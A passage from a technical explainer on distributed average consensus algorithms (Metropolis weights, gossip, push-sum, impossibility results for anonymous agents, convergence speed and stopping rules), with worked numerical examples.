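On two-way links, the agents can solve this by giving each other the same weight. If wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ on every link, column i has the same entries as row i and therefore the same sum. Each link then raises one agent's estimate by as much as it lowers the other's. If agent 1's estimate is 12 metres, agent 2's is 24 and the weight between them is one third, the link raises agent 1's estimate by 4 metres and lowers agent 2's by 4. The two agents on each link only need a way to agree on their shared weight, and the weights an agent gives its neighbours must not add up to more than one.

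### A constant step

The simplest solution is to use one weight, β, on every link in the network.

1. Before the start, the designer gives every agent the same β, which must be smaller than one divided by the largest degree.
2. In each round, every agent sends its estimate to its neighbours.
3. For each neighbour, the agent adds β times the difference between the neighbour's estimate and its own.

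An agent with dᵢ neighbours gives its own estimate a weight of 1 − βdᵢ, which is positive because of the limit on β. In the line of three reservoir gauges, the largest degree is two, so β = 1/3 is small enough. The readings of 12, 24 and 18 metres become 16, 18 and 20 after one round and 16.67, 18 and 19.33 after two. Their mean stays at 18 metres, and they converge to it. With equal attention, they settled on 18.86 metres.

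No agent can observe the largest degree in the network, so the designer has to supply an upper bound. In a group of n agents, each has at most n − 1 neighbours, so anyone who knows n can safely choose β = 1/n.

The estimates can diverge if β is too large, whereas a β that is too small only slows convergence. Suppose the designer of the ten-agent star chooses β = 1/4, unaware that the hub has nine neighbours. If the hub starts at 10 and the leaves at 0, the hub moves to −12.5 after one round and the leaves move to 2.5. The gap between them grows from 10 to 15, and by another 50% in every later round. The mean is still 1, the initial crowd average, so preserving the mean does not guarantee that the agents converge to it.

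### Metropolis weights

Agents can avoid the need for a bound by choosing a separate weight for each link. Xiao, Boyd and Lall (2006), in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, use

wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the degrees of the two agents on the link. They adapted the formula from the Metropolis algorithm, a method of drawing random samples. The agents proceed as follows.

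1. Each agent counts its neighbours.
2. It sends this count to all of them.
3. For each link, it takes the larger of the two counts, adds one and divides one by the result.
4. It keeps whatever weight remains for its own estimate.
5. The agents then average with these weights, round after round.

The agents at both ends of a link calculate the same weight, so W is doubly stochastic. An agent needs to know its neighbours' degrees, but not the map of the network, its largest degree or n. Because the weight uses the larger of the two degrees, each of agent i's links has a weight of at most 1/(1 + dᵢ), so the agent keeps at least 1/(1 + dᵢ) for itself. This self-weight prevents the oscillation of the two gauges.

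In the ten-agent star, the hub has nine neighbours and each leaf has one. Every link therefore gets a weight of 1/10. The hub keeps 1/10 for itself, and each leaf keeps 9/10. All ten influence weights are now 1/10, and the variance of the consensus falls from 0.173σ² to 0.1σ², the variance of the crowd average. The improvement is greater in a larger star. With 1,000 agents and no change to the links, the effective crowd size rises from about 9 to 1,000.

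The hub reaches the crowd average after the first round, as it did with equal attention, but now it stays there, because its new estimate in every round is one tenth of the total of all ten estimates, and that total never changes. Each leaf then closes a tenth of its remaining distance to the crowd average per round. Equal influence therefore takes more rounds in this star, since a leaf with equal attention moves halfway towards the hub each round.

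A constant step of 1/10 would give the star the same weights. The two methods give different weights when, for example, one relay in a sensor network has 50 neighbours and every other sensor has four. A constant step must then be below 1/50 on every link, even those far from the relay. Metropolis weights are 1/51 on the relay's links and 1/5 on the rest.

Metropolis weights are usually not the fastest possible, but standard methods for finding the fastest weights require a map of the whole network. *Distributed computation of fast consensus weights using ADMM* (Rokade and Kalaimani, 2020) gives a method for agents to compute such weights themselves. Each agent has to store an estimate of the entire weight matrix and exchange it with its neighbours, and must also know n or share an upper bound on n with the others. This preparation may be worthwhile for a fixed network that will run many averaging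 tasks, but the agents would have to repeat it each time the network's links changed.

### Pairwise gossip

A constant step and Metropolis weights both assume that all the agents update at the same time. Lavaei and Murray describe gossip algorithms as a common choice when agents can't do this. In the simplest version, an agent wakes at a random time, picks one neighbour and exchanges estimates with it. Both then adopt the average of their two estimates.

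The agents don't need to know any degrees or bounds, or share a clock. When two agents meet and average their readings, the total stays the same because one gains what the other loses. If gauges 2 and 3 meet first, the readings of 12, 24 and 18 metres become 12, 21 and 21. If gauges 1 and 2 meet next, the readings become 16.5, 16.5 and 21. The sum is 54 each time, so the group still converges to 18 metres, as long as every linked pair keeps meeting.

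Gossip requires both agents to update, which is awkward for radios, where one transmission may reach several listeners and the sender does not hear back from them. In broadcast gossip, one agent at a time transmits its estimate, and each listener moves part of the way towards it while the sender keeps its own estimate unchanged. If listeners move halfway and gauge 2 transmits first, the readings become 18, 24 and 21, and their mean rises from 18 to 21 metres. If gauge 1 transmits first, the mean falls to 16, and if gauge 3 does, it falls to 17.

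The average of 21, 16 and 17 is 18, so the procedure is right on average over the random order of transmissions. But an operator normally has only one run, and Wu and Rabbat (2018), in *Broadcast Gossip Algorithms for Consensus on Strongly Connected Digraphs*, point out that any single run ends at a random value near the crowd average. In their simulations, that value could be far from the average.

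Wu and Rabbat correct this by giving each agent a companion variable, a second number that tracks how far its estimate has moved. When gauge 1 rises from 12 to 18 metres, its companion variable falls from 0 to −6, so the two still add up to 12. Agents broadcast both numbers, and the listeners gradually feed the companion values back into their own estimates. To keep the total unchanged, the listeners together must take up exactly the amount the sender gives up. If there are four listeners, each should take a quarter, so someone has to know there are four. Without this information, the agents still reach a consensus, but it is a weighted average that need not equal the crowd average.

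### Push-sum on one-way links

If one agent's radio is stronger than another's, the agent with the weaker radio may receive messages from the other but be unable to reply. The two then cannot agree on a common weight or both move to the midpoint of their values. Push-sum, which Chen and colleagues call ratio consensus, avoids this problem by having agents divide what they send instead of weighting what they receive. Each agent sets one column of the weight matrix and can make it sum to one by choosing its own shares.

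Each agent holds two numbers, a value and a counter. The value begins as the agent's starting estimate and the counter begins at 1. The version in *Distributed Average Consensus in Wireless Multi-Agent Systems with Over-the-Air Aggregation* (2025) works like this:

1. An agent divides its value and its counter by one plus its out-degree, the number of agents that receive its messages.
2. It keeps one share of each and sends one share of each to every listener.
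3. It adds up the shares it has kept and received to get its new value and counter.
4. It reports the value divided by the counter as its estimate.

The three agents from the earlier one-way example start with estimates of 10, 20 and 30. Agent 1 sends to agent 2, agent 2 sends to agents 1 and 3, and agent 3 sends to agent 1. Agents 1 and 3 therefore split their numbers into halves, and agent 2 splits its numbers into thirds. In the first round, agent 1 keeps 5 and receives 6.67 from agent 2 and 15 from agent 3, so its new value is 26.67. Its new counter is ½ + ⅓ + ½ = 1.33, so it reports 26.67/1.33 = 20.

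| | Agent 1: value, counter | Reports | Agent 2: value, counter | Reports | Agent 3: value, counter | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 1 | 10 | 20, 1 | 20 | 30, 1 | 30 |
| After round 1 | 26.67, 1.33 | 20 | 11.67, 0.83 | 14 | 21.67, 0.83 | 26 |
| After round 2 | 28.06, 1.36 | 20.61 | 17.22, 0.94 | 18.24 | 14.72, 0.69 | 21.20 |
| After round 3 | 27.13, 1.34 | 20.21 | 19.77, 1.00 | 19.86 | 13.10, 0.66 | 19.79 |
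| In the limit | 26.67, 1.33 | 20 | 20, 1 | 20 | 13.33, 0.67 | 20 |

The values always add up to 60 and the counters to 3. They spread unevenly because agent 1 receives from two agents and agent 3 from only one. But values and counters travel along the same links in the same proportions, so in the long run each agent's share of the 60 equals its share of the 3. Agent 1, for example, ends with four ninths of each. When it divides its value by its counter, the four ninths cancel and leave 60/3 = 20, which is the crowd average, whereas these agents agreed on 18 when they averaged what they heard.

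An agent does not always have to send to all its listeners at once. *Low complexity convergence rate bounds for push-sum algorithms with homogeneous correlation structure* (2025) analyses a general form of push-sum in which the shares vary randomly from round to round. For example, an agent might send half of its value and counter to one listener chosen at random. An agent that can message a single listener needs to know of at least one, but not how many there are.

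Other methods for one-way links avoid the division. *Average Consensus with Dynamic Compression in Bandwidth-Limited Directed Networks* (2025) describes surplus consensus, in which each agent keeps a surplus alongside its estimate, much like the companion variable in Wu and Rabbat's method. The total of estimates and surpluses stays constant. An agent can choose the weights for incoming estimates by counting the agents it hears, but it still needs to know its out-degree to split its surplus. *A Linear Push-Pull Average Consensus Algorithm for Delay-Prone Networks* (2025) extends this approach to messages that arrive late, and its agents still reach the exact average.

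### What agents cannot compute without their out-degree

An agent can count the agents it hears, but on one-way links it cannot directly observe how many agents hear it. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2015), in *Fundamental limitations for anonymous distributed systems with broadcast communications*, asked whether a more sophisticated algorithm could do without this number. Their agents have unlimited memory and computing power, and each can tell its incoming links apart. But the agents are deterministic (they use no random numbers) and anonymous (they have no identifiers and all run the same program). They update in step, and each broadcasts one message to all its listeners without knowing how many there are.

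Such agents can compute only functions that depend on which values are present, not on how many agents hold each one. They can find the minimum and maximum, but not the mean, median, variance or majority choice. Boldi and Vigna proved this in 1997 for agents that also cannot tell their incoming links apart.

A pair of small networks shows why. The first has three agents. A hears B and C, and each of them hears A. A starts at 30, B at 10 and C at 20, so the crowd average is 20. The second network adds an agent, A′, which also starts at 30. Both A and A′ hear B and C, but B hears only A, and C hears only A′. The crowd average is 22.5.

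A and A′ run the same program from the same starting estimate and have no other information, so they broadcast the same message in the first round. C therefore receives from A′ what it received from A in the first network, and B receives the same message from A as before. B and C then broadcast what they did in the first network, so A and A′ both receive what A received there. The same argument applies in every later round, so an algorithm that gives 20 in the first network must also give 20 in the second, where the right answer is 22.5.

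From the agents' point of view, the two networks differ only in out-degree, the number of listeners each agent has. In the first, A has two listeners, while B and C have one each. In the second, A and A′ have one each, while B and C have two each. An agent that knew its exact number of listeners could tell the networks apart, but one that knew only that it had one or two could not. A guarantee that all links run both ways would also be enough, since it would rule out the second network, in which A hears C but C does not hear A. This guarantee is why Metropolis weights can work without explicit information about out-degrees.

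Knowing the network's structure does not help an agent that does not know its own place in it. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis construct a network with a thick part and a thin part, both arranged in layers. An agent in a given layer hears from the same number of agents in the next layer whichever part it is in, so it can't work out from its messages how many others share its layer. In one version the thick part has 1,534 agents and the thin part has 36. If everyone in the thick part starts at 1 and everyone in the thin part starts at 0, the crowd average is 0.98. Swapping the starting values makes it 0.02. Any algorithm that converges in both cases gives the same answer in both, so its error is 0.47 or more in at least one of them. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a useful approximation on every network.

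This result applies to DeGroot averaging on one-way links if each agent chooses its weights from what it can observe. It does not apply if a designer calculates and installs the weights, because they then bring in outside information. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis consider installing weights much the same as telling the agents their out-degrees.

They name four ways out:

- **The out-degree, or equivalent information.** Push-sum uses it. An installer can supply the number, but it goes out of date when links appear or fail. In some systems a listener can occasionally transmit at higher power to tell the sender that its messages are arriving.
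- **Identifiers.** If each starting estimate carries its owner's name, agents can flood the network with the labelled estimates and count each one once.
- **Randomisation.** Agents can draw random numbers.
- **Asynchronous updates with suitable properties.** The timing or order of the updates can provide information that agents updating in step do not have.

Randomisation helps because agents can find the smallest of their random draws by flooding and use it to estimate how many agents there are. If each of n agents draws a number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the smallest draw has mean 1/n, so the agents can estimate n by repeating the draw many times and averaging the minima. If each agent instead draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1/x, where x is its positive starting estimate, the smallest draw has a mean of one divided by the sum of all the starting estimates.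 The agents can then divide the estimated sum by the estimated n. The result is a random approximation of the average, and its precision depends on the number of repetitions. *Randomization and quantization for average consensus* (2018) gives a randomised algorithm for averaging on changing one-way networks without identifiers, in a time proportional to n.

### Two-way links that keep changing

On two-way links, an agent can learn its out-degree by counting the agents it hears, though it has to recount every round if the links change. Xiao and colleagues prove that agents who recalculate their Metropolis weights every round still converge to the crowd average, even if the network is never connected in any single round, as long as the links that keep recurring would together connect everyone. Every round preserves the mean, whatever its links, and no round can increase the sum of squared distances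 from the mean. With equal attention, the agreed value would depend on the order in which the links came and went.

Their theorem does not guarantee any particular speed of convergence, because the gaps between useful links could keep growing. If the links always connect the group within some fixed number of rounds, the disagreement shrinks at least geometrically.

Metropolis weights also require neighbours to exchange degrees before they average, so each link has to last for two messages. If it lasts for only one, an agent learns its current degree only when the estimates arrive, which is too late to tell its neighbours. In *Average Consensus: A Little Learning Goes A Long Way*, Bernadette Charron-Bost and Patrick Lambein-Monette have each agent remember its largest degree so far. The agent already knows this number, so it can send it with its estimate. The agents at both ends of a link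 can then put the two remembered degrees into the Metropolis formula and get the same weight.

The remembered degree may be too small, however. Suppose an agent with an estimate of 18 metres has never had more than one neighbour, and it then meets four agents with the same history, all with estimates of 24 metres. The formula gives each link a weight of one half, so the agent adds half of the 6-metre difference four times and reaches 30 metres, which is higher than any agent's previous estimate. The four neighbours each fall to 21, so the total is still 114 and the mean is unchanged. From the next round, the agent uses a degree of four and gives each neighbour a weight of at most one fifth.

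Charron-Bost and Lambein-Monette (2022), in *Computing Outside the Box*, accept these excursions. An agent's largest degree so far can never exceed n − 1, so it can rise only a limited number of times and the overshooting eventually stops. They prove that the group converges to the crowd average in polynomial time, without identifiers, random numbers or any knowledge of the network. However, an early estimate can lie outside the range of the agents' measurements, and a controller that acts on the estimates before they settle would have to allow for that.

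### Means, totals and the size of the group

Agents can reach average consensus without learning how many of them there are. Suppose three agents with estimates of 10, 20 and 30 form a circle with two-way links, and six agents form a larger one with estimates of 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 30 in order. In both circles, an agent with 20 has neighbours with 10 and 30, and the agents with 10 and 30 also have the same neighbouring estimates in each. Deterministic anonymous agents therefore cannot tell which circle they are in. The mean is 20 in both, but the total is 60 in the smaller circle and 120 in the larger.

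Charron-Bost and Lambein-Monette (2024), in *Brief Announcement: Know Your Audience*, map what deterministic anonymous agents can compute on fixed and changing networks under different assumptions about communication. The main levels are these:

| What the agents have | What the answer can depend on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts to an unknown number of listeners | Which values are present | Minimum, maximum |
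| Known out-degrees or two-way links | The fraction of agents holding each value | Mean, median, majority |
| The same, plus n or one marked leader | The number of agents holding each value | Total, group size |

*Distributed anonymous discrete function computation* (2010) establishes the middle level for fixed two-way networks, and *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* (2022) extends it to changing ones.

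If one agent is designated as leader, the group can compute the total of the original estimates from their mean. The group runs a second average in which the leader starts at 1 and everyone else at 0. This average converges to 1/n, where n is the number of agents, so each agent can recover n and multiply the mean by it. After a finite number of rounds, though, each agent's value is usually only close to 1/n, and the agents do not know how close.

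Di Luna and Viglietta (2026), in *Computation in Anonymous Directed Dynamic Networks*, show how agents can find their exact number, n, and know when they have it. The network's one-way links may change completely in every round, as long as it stays strongly connected, and an agent may learn its out-degree only after sending. With one leader, every agent can halt with the right answer after 2n − 1 rounds. Di Luna and Viglietta prove that no algorithm can guarantee to finish sooner on every such network. The best previous bound for one-way networks was exponential in n. The agents can also compute the mean, the total or any other computable function of the starting estimates within the same 2n − 1 rounds. If agents never learn anything about their out-degrees, counting is impossible even with a leader.

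This method needs far more memory and bandwidth than averaging. Each agent stores a growing record of who could have heard what, broadcasts all of it, and solves a system of up to n equations in each round. A push-sum agent stores and sends only two numbers, so push-sum is more practical for a small sensor that knows its out-degree and needs only an approximate mean.

These impossibility results concern the worst case, and many networks are less symmetrical than the ones in the proofs. Rybicki, Verbitsky and Zhukovskii (2026), in *What can be computed in average anonymous networks?*, study random two-way networks in which each pair of agents has the same chance of a link. Over a wide range of link probabilities, each agent can create its own identifier after one round in which every agent broadcasts its degree. The probability that all the identifiers are different approaches one as the network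 grows. With distinct identifiers, the agents can compute the mean by flooding. The result does not carry over to sensors in a regular grid, where most interior agents have four neighbours that each have four neighbours, so exchanging degrees once does not tell them apart.

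## Deciding how many rounds to run

With fixed weights, a group usually keeps getting closer to consensus without reaching it exactly, so someone has to decide when the estimates are close enough. A designer who knows W can calculate the number of rounds in advance. Agents that know nothing about the network cannot reliably tell when they have finished, but a bound on its size gives them a safe stopping rule.

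### The second eigenvalue

Some patterns of disagreement keep their shape as they shrink from round to round. The three reservoir gauges in a line, with equal attention, have two such patterns. In the first, gauge 1 reads 1 metre above the consensus, gauge 2 is at the consensus and gauge 3 reads 1 metre below. One round later, gauge 1 is half a metre above and gauge 3 is half a metre below. The factor of ½ is an eigenvalue of W. In the second pattern, the outer gauges are on one side of the consensus and the middle gauge is on the other. Its eigenvalue is −1/6, so it shrinks to a sixth of its size each round and changes sign.

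The readings of 12, 24 and 18 metres combine both patterns. The gap between the highest and lowest fell from 12 metres to 3 in the first round, mainly because the faster pattern nearly vanished. It then fell to 1.5 and halves each round after that.

In the long run only the slowest pattern matters. Its speed depends on the second eigenvalue, λ, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W other than one. Each round multiplies the remaining disagreement by about λ, so

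halving time = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

Disagreement halves every 6.6 rounds when λ is 0.9 and every 69 rounds when λ is 0.99. Reducing it a thousandfold takes about ten halvings.

If linked agents give each other the same weight, as with Metropolis weights, the formula leads to a guarantee. The square root of the summed squared distances from the crowd average then shrinks by at least a factor of λ in every round, including the first. If the starting estimates span a range R, this quantity is at most R√n/2 at the start. Every agent is therefore within ε of the crowd average once the number of rounds reaches

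t = ln(R√n/2ε) / (−ln λ)

Choosing an ε far below σ/√n, the typical error of the crowd average itself, does little to improve the estimates. If messages are noisy, the extra rounds can add error.

### Speed and accuracy are separate

The effective crowd size depends on the influence weights, which W determines through its eigenvalue of one. The speed depends on the other eigenvalues. Neither predicts the other, as these stars and rings show:

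| Network | Weights | λ | Rounds to halve disagreement | Rounds to cut it a thousandfold | Effective crowd size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star of 10 | Equal attention | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Star of 10 | Metropolis | 0.9 | 6.6 | 66 | 10 |
| Star of 1,000 | Equal attention | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Star of 1,000 | Metropolis | 0.999 | 693 | 6,904 | 1,000 |
| Ring of 10 | One third each | 0.873 | 5.1 | 51 | 10 |
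| Ring of 100 | One third each | 0.9987 | 527 | 5,248 | 100 |

In the star, equal attention is fast because every leaf puts half its weight on the hub, which also gives the hub too much influence. In the ring, all nodes have equal influence from the start, but high readings on one side can offset low readings on the other only by passing from neighbour to neighbour. The ring's halving time grows with the square of its size, so a ring ten times as large takes about a hundred times as long.

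How fast a group agrees therefore doesn't show how good its answer is. A group can agree quickly on a good answer, as when everyone hears everyone and weights all estimates equally.

The halving time can be misleading when the weights are lopsided, because it describes the disagreement only after an initial phase that can be long. In the line whose agents give three quarters of their weight to the agent in front, λ stays below 0.87 at any length, which gives a halving time of at most five rounds. But in a line of 100 agents, the first agent has two thirds of the influence, and its estimate needs 99 rounds to reach the last agent.

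### Groups that mostly listen to themselves

Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, studied how division into groups affects speed. Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people. In their simplest model, a population consists of m equally large groups, or islands. Any two members of the same island have a link with probability p_s, and any two members of different islands with a lower probability p_d. With p̄ as the average probability over all islands, they measure homophily by

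h = (p_s − p_d) / (m p̄)

which is zero if agents ignore group membership and one if they link only within their own group. For two islands, h is the share of an agent's links inside its own group minus the share outside.

In large random networks of this kind, all agents give their neighbours equal weight, and the time to consensus is approximately

ln n / ln(1/h)

The approximation is accurate to within a factor of two, with a probability that approaches one as n grows. Consensus here means the typical distance from the final value is below a small multiple of 1/n. For 1,000 agents on two islands, the approximation gives 31 rounds if 90 per cent of links stay within the group, and 342 if 99 per cent do.

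The number of links per agent hardly affects how many rounds are needed, provided the network is not too sparse. Doubling everyone's links in the same proportions doesn't change each group's share of attention. Members of a group soon agree, and the remaining rounds close the gap between groups. If two groups have settled on estimates of 10 and 20 metres and keep 90 per cent of their links inside the group, one round moves them to about 11 and 19, and the next to 11.8 and 18.2.

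A designer can therefore estimate the speed from group-level figures without mapping every link. For groups of unequal size, Golub and Jackson replace h with the second-largest eigenvalue of a small table of the fraction of each group's links that go to every other group. An earlier version of their paper, *How Homophily Affects Communication in Networks*, compared the prediction with convergence times on more than eighty high-school friendship networks and found a good fit.

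### Bounds for an unknown network

A designer who knows the number of agents but not the links can use a worst-case bound. Olshevsky (2016), in *Fast Algorithms for Distributed Optimization and Hypothesis Testing*, gives one for lazy Metropolis weights, which are

wᵢⱼ = 1/(2 max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

Every agent then keeps at least half its weight on its own estimate. On any fixed, connected two-way network of n agents, each round multiplies the sum of squared distances from the crowd average by at most 1 − 1/(37n²). The number of rounds needed to shrink that sum by a given factor therefore grows no faster than n², regardless of how many neighbors each agent has.

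The bound is safe but very loose. For 100 agents, it guarantees a thousandfold reduction in distance after about 5.1 million rounds. A ring of 100 agents with these weights needs about 7,000.

Agents that know an upper bound U on n can use a modified rule that needs far fewer rounds. Each agent calculates the lazy Metropolis average, then adds 1 − 2/(9U + 1) times the change in that average since the previous round. The guaranteed number of rounds grows in proportion to U instead of n². With 100 agents and U = 100, about 15,000 rounds are enough for the thousandfold reduction. But because agents move past the average, their estimates can temporarily leave the range of their neighbours' estimates.

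On some known networks, agents can reach the exact crowd average in a finite number of rounds by changing their weights from round to round. Păun (2025), in *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus*, proves that 2ᵐ agents can do this in m rounds if their links include those of an m-dimensional cube. In each round, every agent pairs with its neighbor along a different dimension of the cube, and the two average their estimates equally. For example, four agents on a square with readings of 10, 20, 30 and 40 can first pair 10 with 20 and 30 with 40, giving 15, 15, 35 and 35. Pairing along the other two sides of the square then gives everyone 25. With these links, 1,024 agents need only ten rounds, but each must know its place in the cube.

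### Why agents may not know they have finished

Choosing a fixed number of rounds requires some knowledge of the whole network. In *How to Stop Consensus Algorithms, locally?*, Xie, You and Wu (2017) point out that an agent can observe neither the initial disagreement nor λ. Agents can find the initial disagreement by passing on the highest and lowest estimates they have heard, but estimating λ is itself iterative and needs its own stopping rule. If the links keep changing, there may be no single λ to estimate.

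In *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks*, Di Luna and Viglietta distinguish algorithms that converge to the average, those that reach it exactly but keep running, and those that reach it and halt. They prove that, without prior information, no deterministic algorithm for anonymous agents can compute the average and halt on every connected network, even if the links are two-way and never change.

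The proof compares two rings. In the first, three agents all start at 0. If the algorithm works, they must halt with the answer 0, say after t rounds. The second ring has 2t + 3 agents, of which one starts at 1 and the rest at 0. The agents farthest from the 1 are t + 1 links away, so no information about it can reach them within t rounds. During those rounds they receive the same messages as the agents in the small ring, so they also halt after t rounds with the answer 0, although the average is 1/(2t + 3).

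That error is small when t is large, but the same argument rules out a useful approximation. Suppose one agent and all agents within t links of it start with 0, while the rest of the ring starts with 1. The average can be brought as close to 1 as desired by making the ring long enough, yet this agent still halts with the answer 0.

If the network is connected in every round, an agent that knows a bound on n can decide when to stop, because it can wait long enough for information from the farthest member to arrive. Agents with a single leader can also decide when to stop, by using Di Luna and Viglietta's counting method. But if the network can split for an unlimited time, even knowing n is not enough. For example, three agents in a ring that have the same reading and have lost contact with everyone else cannot distinguish their ring from a ring of n agents that all have that reading.

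### How local stopping rules misfire

A rule that stops each agent when its own estimate has almost stopped changing fails when two groups are only weakly connected.

In a network of 100 agents split into two groups of 50, everyone exchanges estimates with everyone else in their group, and a single bridge link connects one agent in each group. All agents use Metropolis weights. One group starts at 10 metres and the other at 20, so the crowd average is 15. In the first round, the two bridge agents each move by about 0.2 metres. After that, no agent's estimate changes by as much as 0.004 metres in a round. If agents stop once their estimates change by less than a centimetre in a round, half of them report about 10 metres and the other half about 20. The gap between the groups takes about 920 rounds to halve.

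The same danger arises in other distributed calculations. *System-Wide Termination in Distributed Betweenness Centrality Computation* (2026) concerns agents that compute how often each of them lies on the shortest routes between others. If agents stop when their own values settle, information may not yet have crossed the network, and other agents can end up with wrong values.

Comparing estimates with neighbours is not much safer. In the two-group example, 98 agents see only estimates within about 0.2 metres of their own, while the two bridge agents see a gap of about 9.6 metres.

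Waiting for several quiet rounds in a row does not solve this either. Xie and colleagues give an example with three agents that start at 0, 0 and 100. Agent 1 hears only agent 2, who gives 99.9 per cent of its weight to itself and the rest to agent 3. Agent 1 sees agreement to within 0.5 in every round, while agent 3 is still at 12.5 after three rounds. The safe number of quiet rounds depends on the starting estimates, so nobody can fix it in advance.

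Even if every agent in the network agrees with its neighbours to within ε, the whole group may not agree to within ε. In a line of 101 agents whose estimates rise by 0.1 metres from each agent to the next, the first and last estimates differ by 10 metres. Xie and colleagues prove that when all neighbours agree to within ε, the total spread of the estimates is less than ε times the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents farthest apart.

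### Stopping rules that work

The diameter is also the information that agents need for a safe rule. Suppose they all know an upper bound B on it. On a fixed network they can use n − 1, or any larger number, if they know only a bound on the group's size. They then check the spread of the estimates while they continue averaging:

1. At the start of a window of B rounds, each agent copies its current estimate into two extra numbers, a high and a low.
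2. In every round, it sends both numbers along with its estimate. It replaces its high with the largest high it holds or hears, and its low with the smallest low.
3. After B rounds, every agent has the highest and lowest estimates from the start of the window.
4. If these differ by less than ε, all the agents stop. Otherwise they begin a new window.

The rule is safe because averaging never increases the spread. If the spread was below ε at the start of the window, it is still below ε at the end. The eventual consensus lies between the highest and lowest estimates, so every agent is within ε of it. If W is doubly stochastic, this consensus is the crowd average.

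The network of three gauges has a diameter of two. With Metropolis weights and a tolerance of 1 metre, the estimates first come within 1 metre of each other in round 5, and the gauges stop in round 8, when the spread is 0.23 metres. In general, the delay between reaching the tolerance and stopping is less than two windows. In the two-group example the diameter is three, so after three rounds every agent knows that the estimates range from 10 to 20 metres and that it must continue.

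Several papers extend this check:

- Saraswat, Khatana and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed finite-time termination for consensus algorithm in switching topologies*, show that it also works when links change. The window must then be long enough for news to cross the changing network.
- If messages can arrive up to τ rounds late, old estimates may still be in transit. *Distributed Finite Time Termination of Consensus in the Presence of Delays* (2017) therefore includes estimates from the last τ rounds and lengthens the window from D to D(τ + 1), where D is the diameter.
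- When each estimate is a list of numbers, such as a position, a separate high and low for every entry would make messages long. *Convex Decreasing Algorithms* (2020) replaces them with a single radius that bounds how far apart the agents' lists can be.
- Makridis, Rikos and colleagues (2025), in *Average Consensus with Dynamic Quantization Framing and Finite-Time Termination*, use highs and lows on one-way links, so that all agents stop in the same round.

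The basic check is unsafe for rules that can make the spread grow, such as Olshevsky's modified rule, unless the designer can bound how far apart the estimates may later move. The check also adds two numbers to every message and requires all agents to start each window together.

Xie and colleagues avoid these common restarts with two counters. An agent's first counter records how many rounds in a row all the neighbours it hears have been within ε of its own estimate, and any larger gap resets it to zero. The agent sets its second counter to one more than the smallest first or second counter it holds or hears. A disagreement anywhere therefore holds down the second counters nearby, and then those farther away. Once any agent's second counter reaches D + 1, the spread across the network is below εD. On a network of diameter 10, setting ε to 1 millimetre guarantees a spread below 1 centimetre.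 In the two-group example, the bridge agents' first counters stay at zero, so nobody's second counter rises above 1, short of the required 4.

Agents with more memory and bandwidth can get the exact answer and stop sooner. Di Luna and Viglietta's algorithm for agents that know an upper bound N on n halts within n + N − 2 rounds on any two-way network that stays connected. A ring of 100 agents with N = 100 would need at most 198 rounds, while averaging would need more than 5,000 for a thousandfold reduction. But as with their counting method, the messages are far larger than single numbers.

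### Stopping before agreement

A group may run out of time long before its estimates agree. The loss from stopping early depends on whether each agent will use its own estimate or someone will collect them all.

In the ring of 100 agents, an agent's estimate after ten rounds is a weighted average of only 21 starting estimates, its own and those of the agents up to ten places away on either side. The weights are unequal, so the effective crowd size is about 9. It grows to about 18 after 40 rounds and about 90 after 1,100, so most of the possible gain in precision comes well before the 5,248 rounds needed to cut disagreement a thousandfold. The group's mean never changes because W is doubly stochastic, so someone who polls all 100 agents gets the crowd average after any number of rounds.

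With other weights, the mean can change a great deal over the rounds. Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019), in *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, call a sequence of growing networks finite-time wise if the group's mean after any fixed number of rounds converges to the true value as the group grows. This happens if and only if, for each number of rounds, the largest share that any agent's starting estimate has in that mean tends to zero. The test resembles Golub and Jackson's test for a wise sequence, but uses the shares after a fixed number of rounds instead of the final influence weights. A sequence can pass either test and fail the other.

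One example joins a star to a fully connected group. Of the 200 agents, 99 are leaves that listen only to the star's hub, and the hub is also linked to one of the 100 agents in the fully connected group. Everyone gives equal weight to the agents they hear. Before the first round, the mean of all 200 estimates has an effective crowd size of 200. After one round, the leaves have all copied the hub, so the hub's starting estimate makes up almost half of the mean, and the effective crowd size drops to about 4. If the averaging continues until consensus, the many links in the connected group reduce the hub's influence to about 1 per cent, and the effective crowd size recovers to about 103. As such networks grow, the consensus converges to the truth, but the mean after one round does not.

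A group arranged in the lopsided line, by contrast, would do better to stop early. No agent has more than two listeners, counting itself, so after k rounds no starting estimate can have a share above 2ᵏ/n in the mean. For any fixed k, this bound tends to zero as the line grows, although the agents at the front dominate the eventual consensus. In a simulation with 100 agents, Bullo and colleagues found that the mean stayed close to the true value for a time roughly proportional to the length of the line, then moved to a lasting error.

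A good result after one round does not guarantee a good result after the next. In another example from Bullo and colleagues, 100 leaves copy 10 intermediate agents, who each give half their weight to a single root. After one round, the root has only a small share in the group's mean. In the second round, the leaves copy estimates that already give half their weight to the root's, and the root's share in the mean rises to nearly one half.

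This cannot happen in large networks with two-way links and equal attention. Bullo and colleagues prove that if the largest share after one round is q, no agent's share exceeds 2√q after any number of rounds. If no agent has more than 0.01 per cent after the first round, none can have more than 2 per cent later, so the mean always has an effective crowd size of at least 50.

Stopping after a few rounds can also be worse than not communicating at all when information is unevenly distributed between groups. Golub and Jackson analyse a population voting on which of two policies is better. For illustration, suppose the majority group has 60 agents and the minority has 40. At first, 27 of the majority and 32 of the minority favour the better policy, so it would win an immediate vote by 59 to 41. The agents then average their opinions, counting support as 1 and opposition as 0, and give about 99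 per cent of their weight to their own group. After one round, everyone in the majority holds an opinion of about 0.45 and votes against the better policy, which loses by 60 to 40. If the gap between the groups shrinks by 2 per cent per round, the majority's opinions do not rise above 0.5 until round 22. This population should vote either immediately or after at least 22 rounds.

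## Checking the starting estimates: bias, shared errors, unequal quality and missing signals

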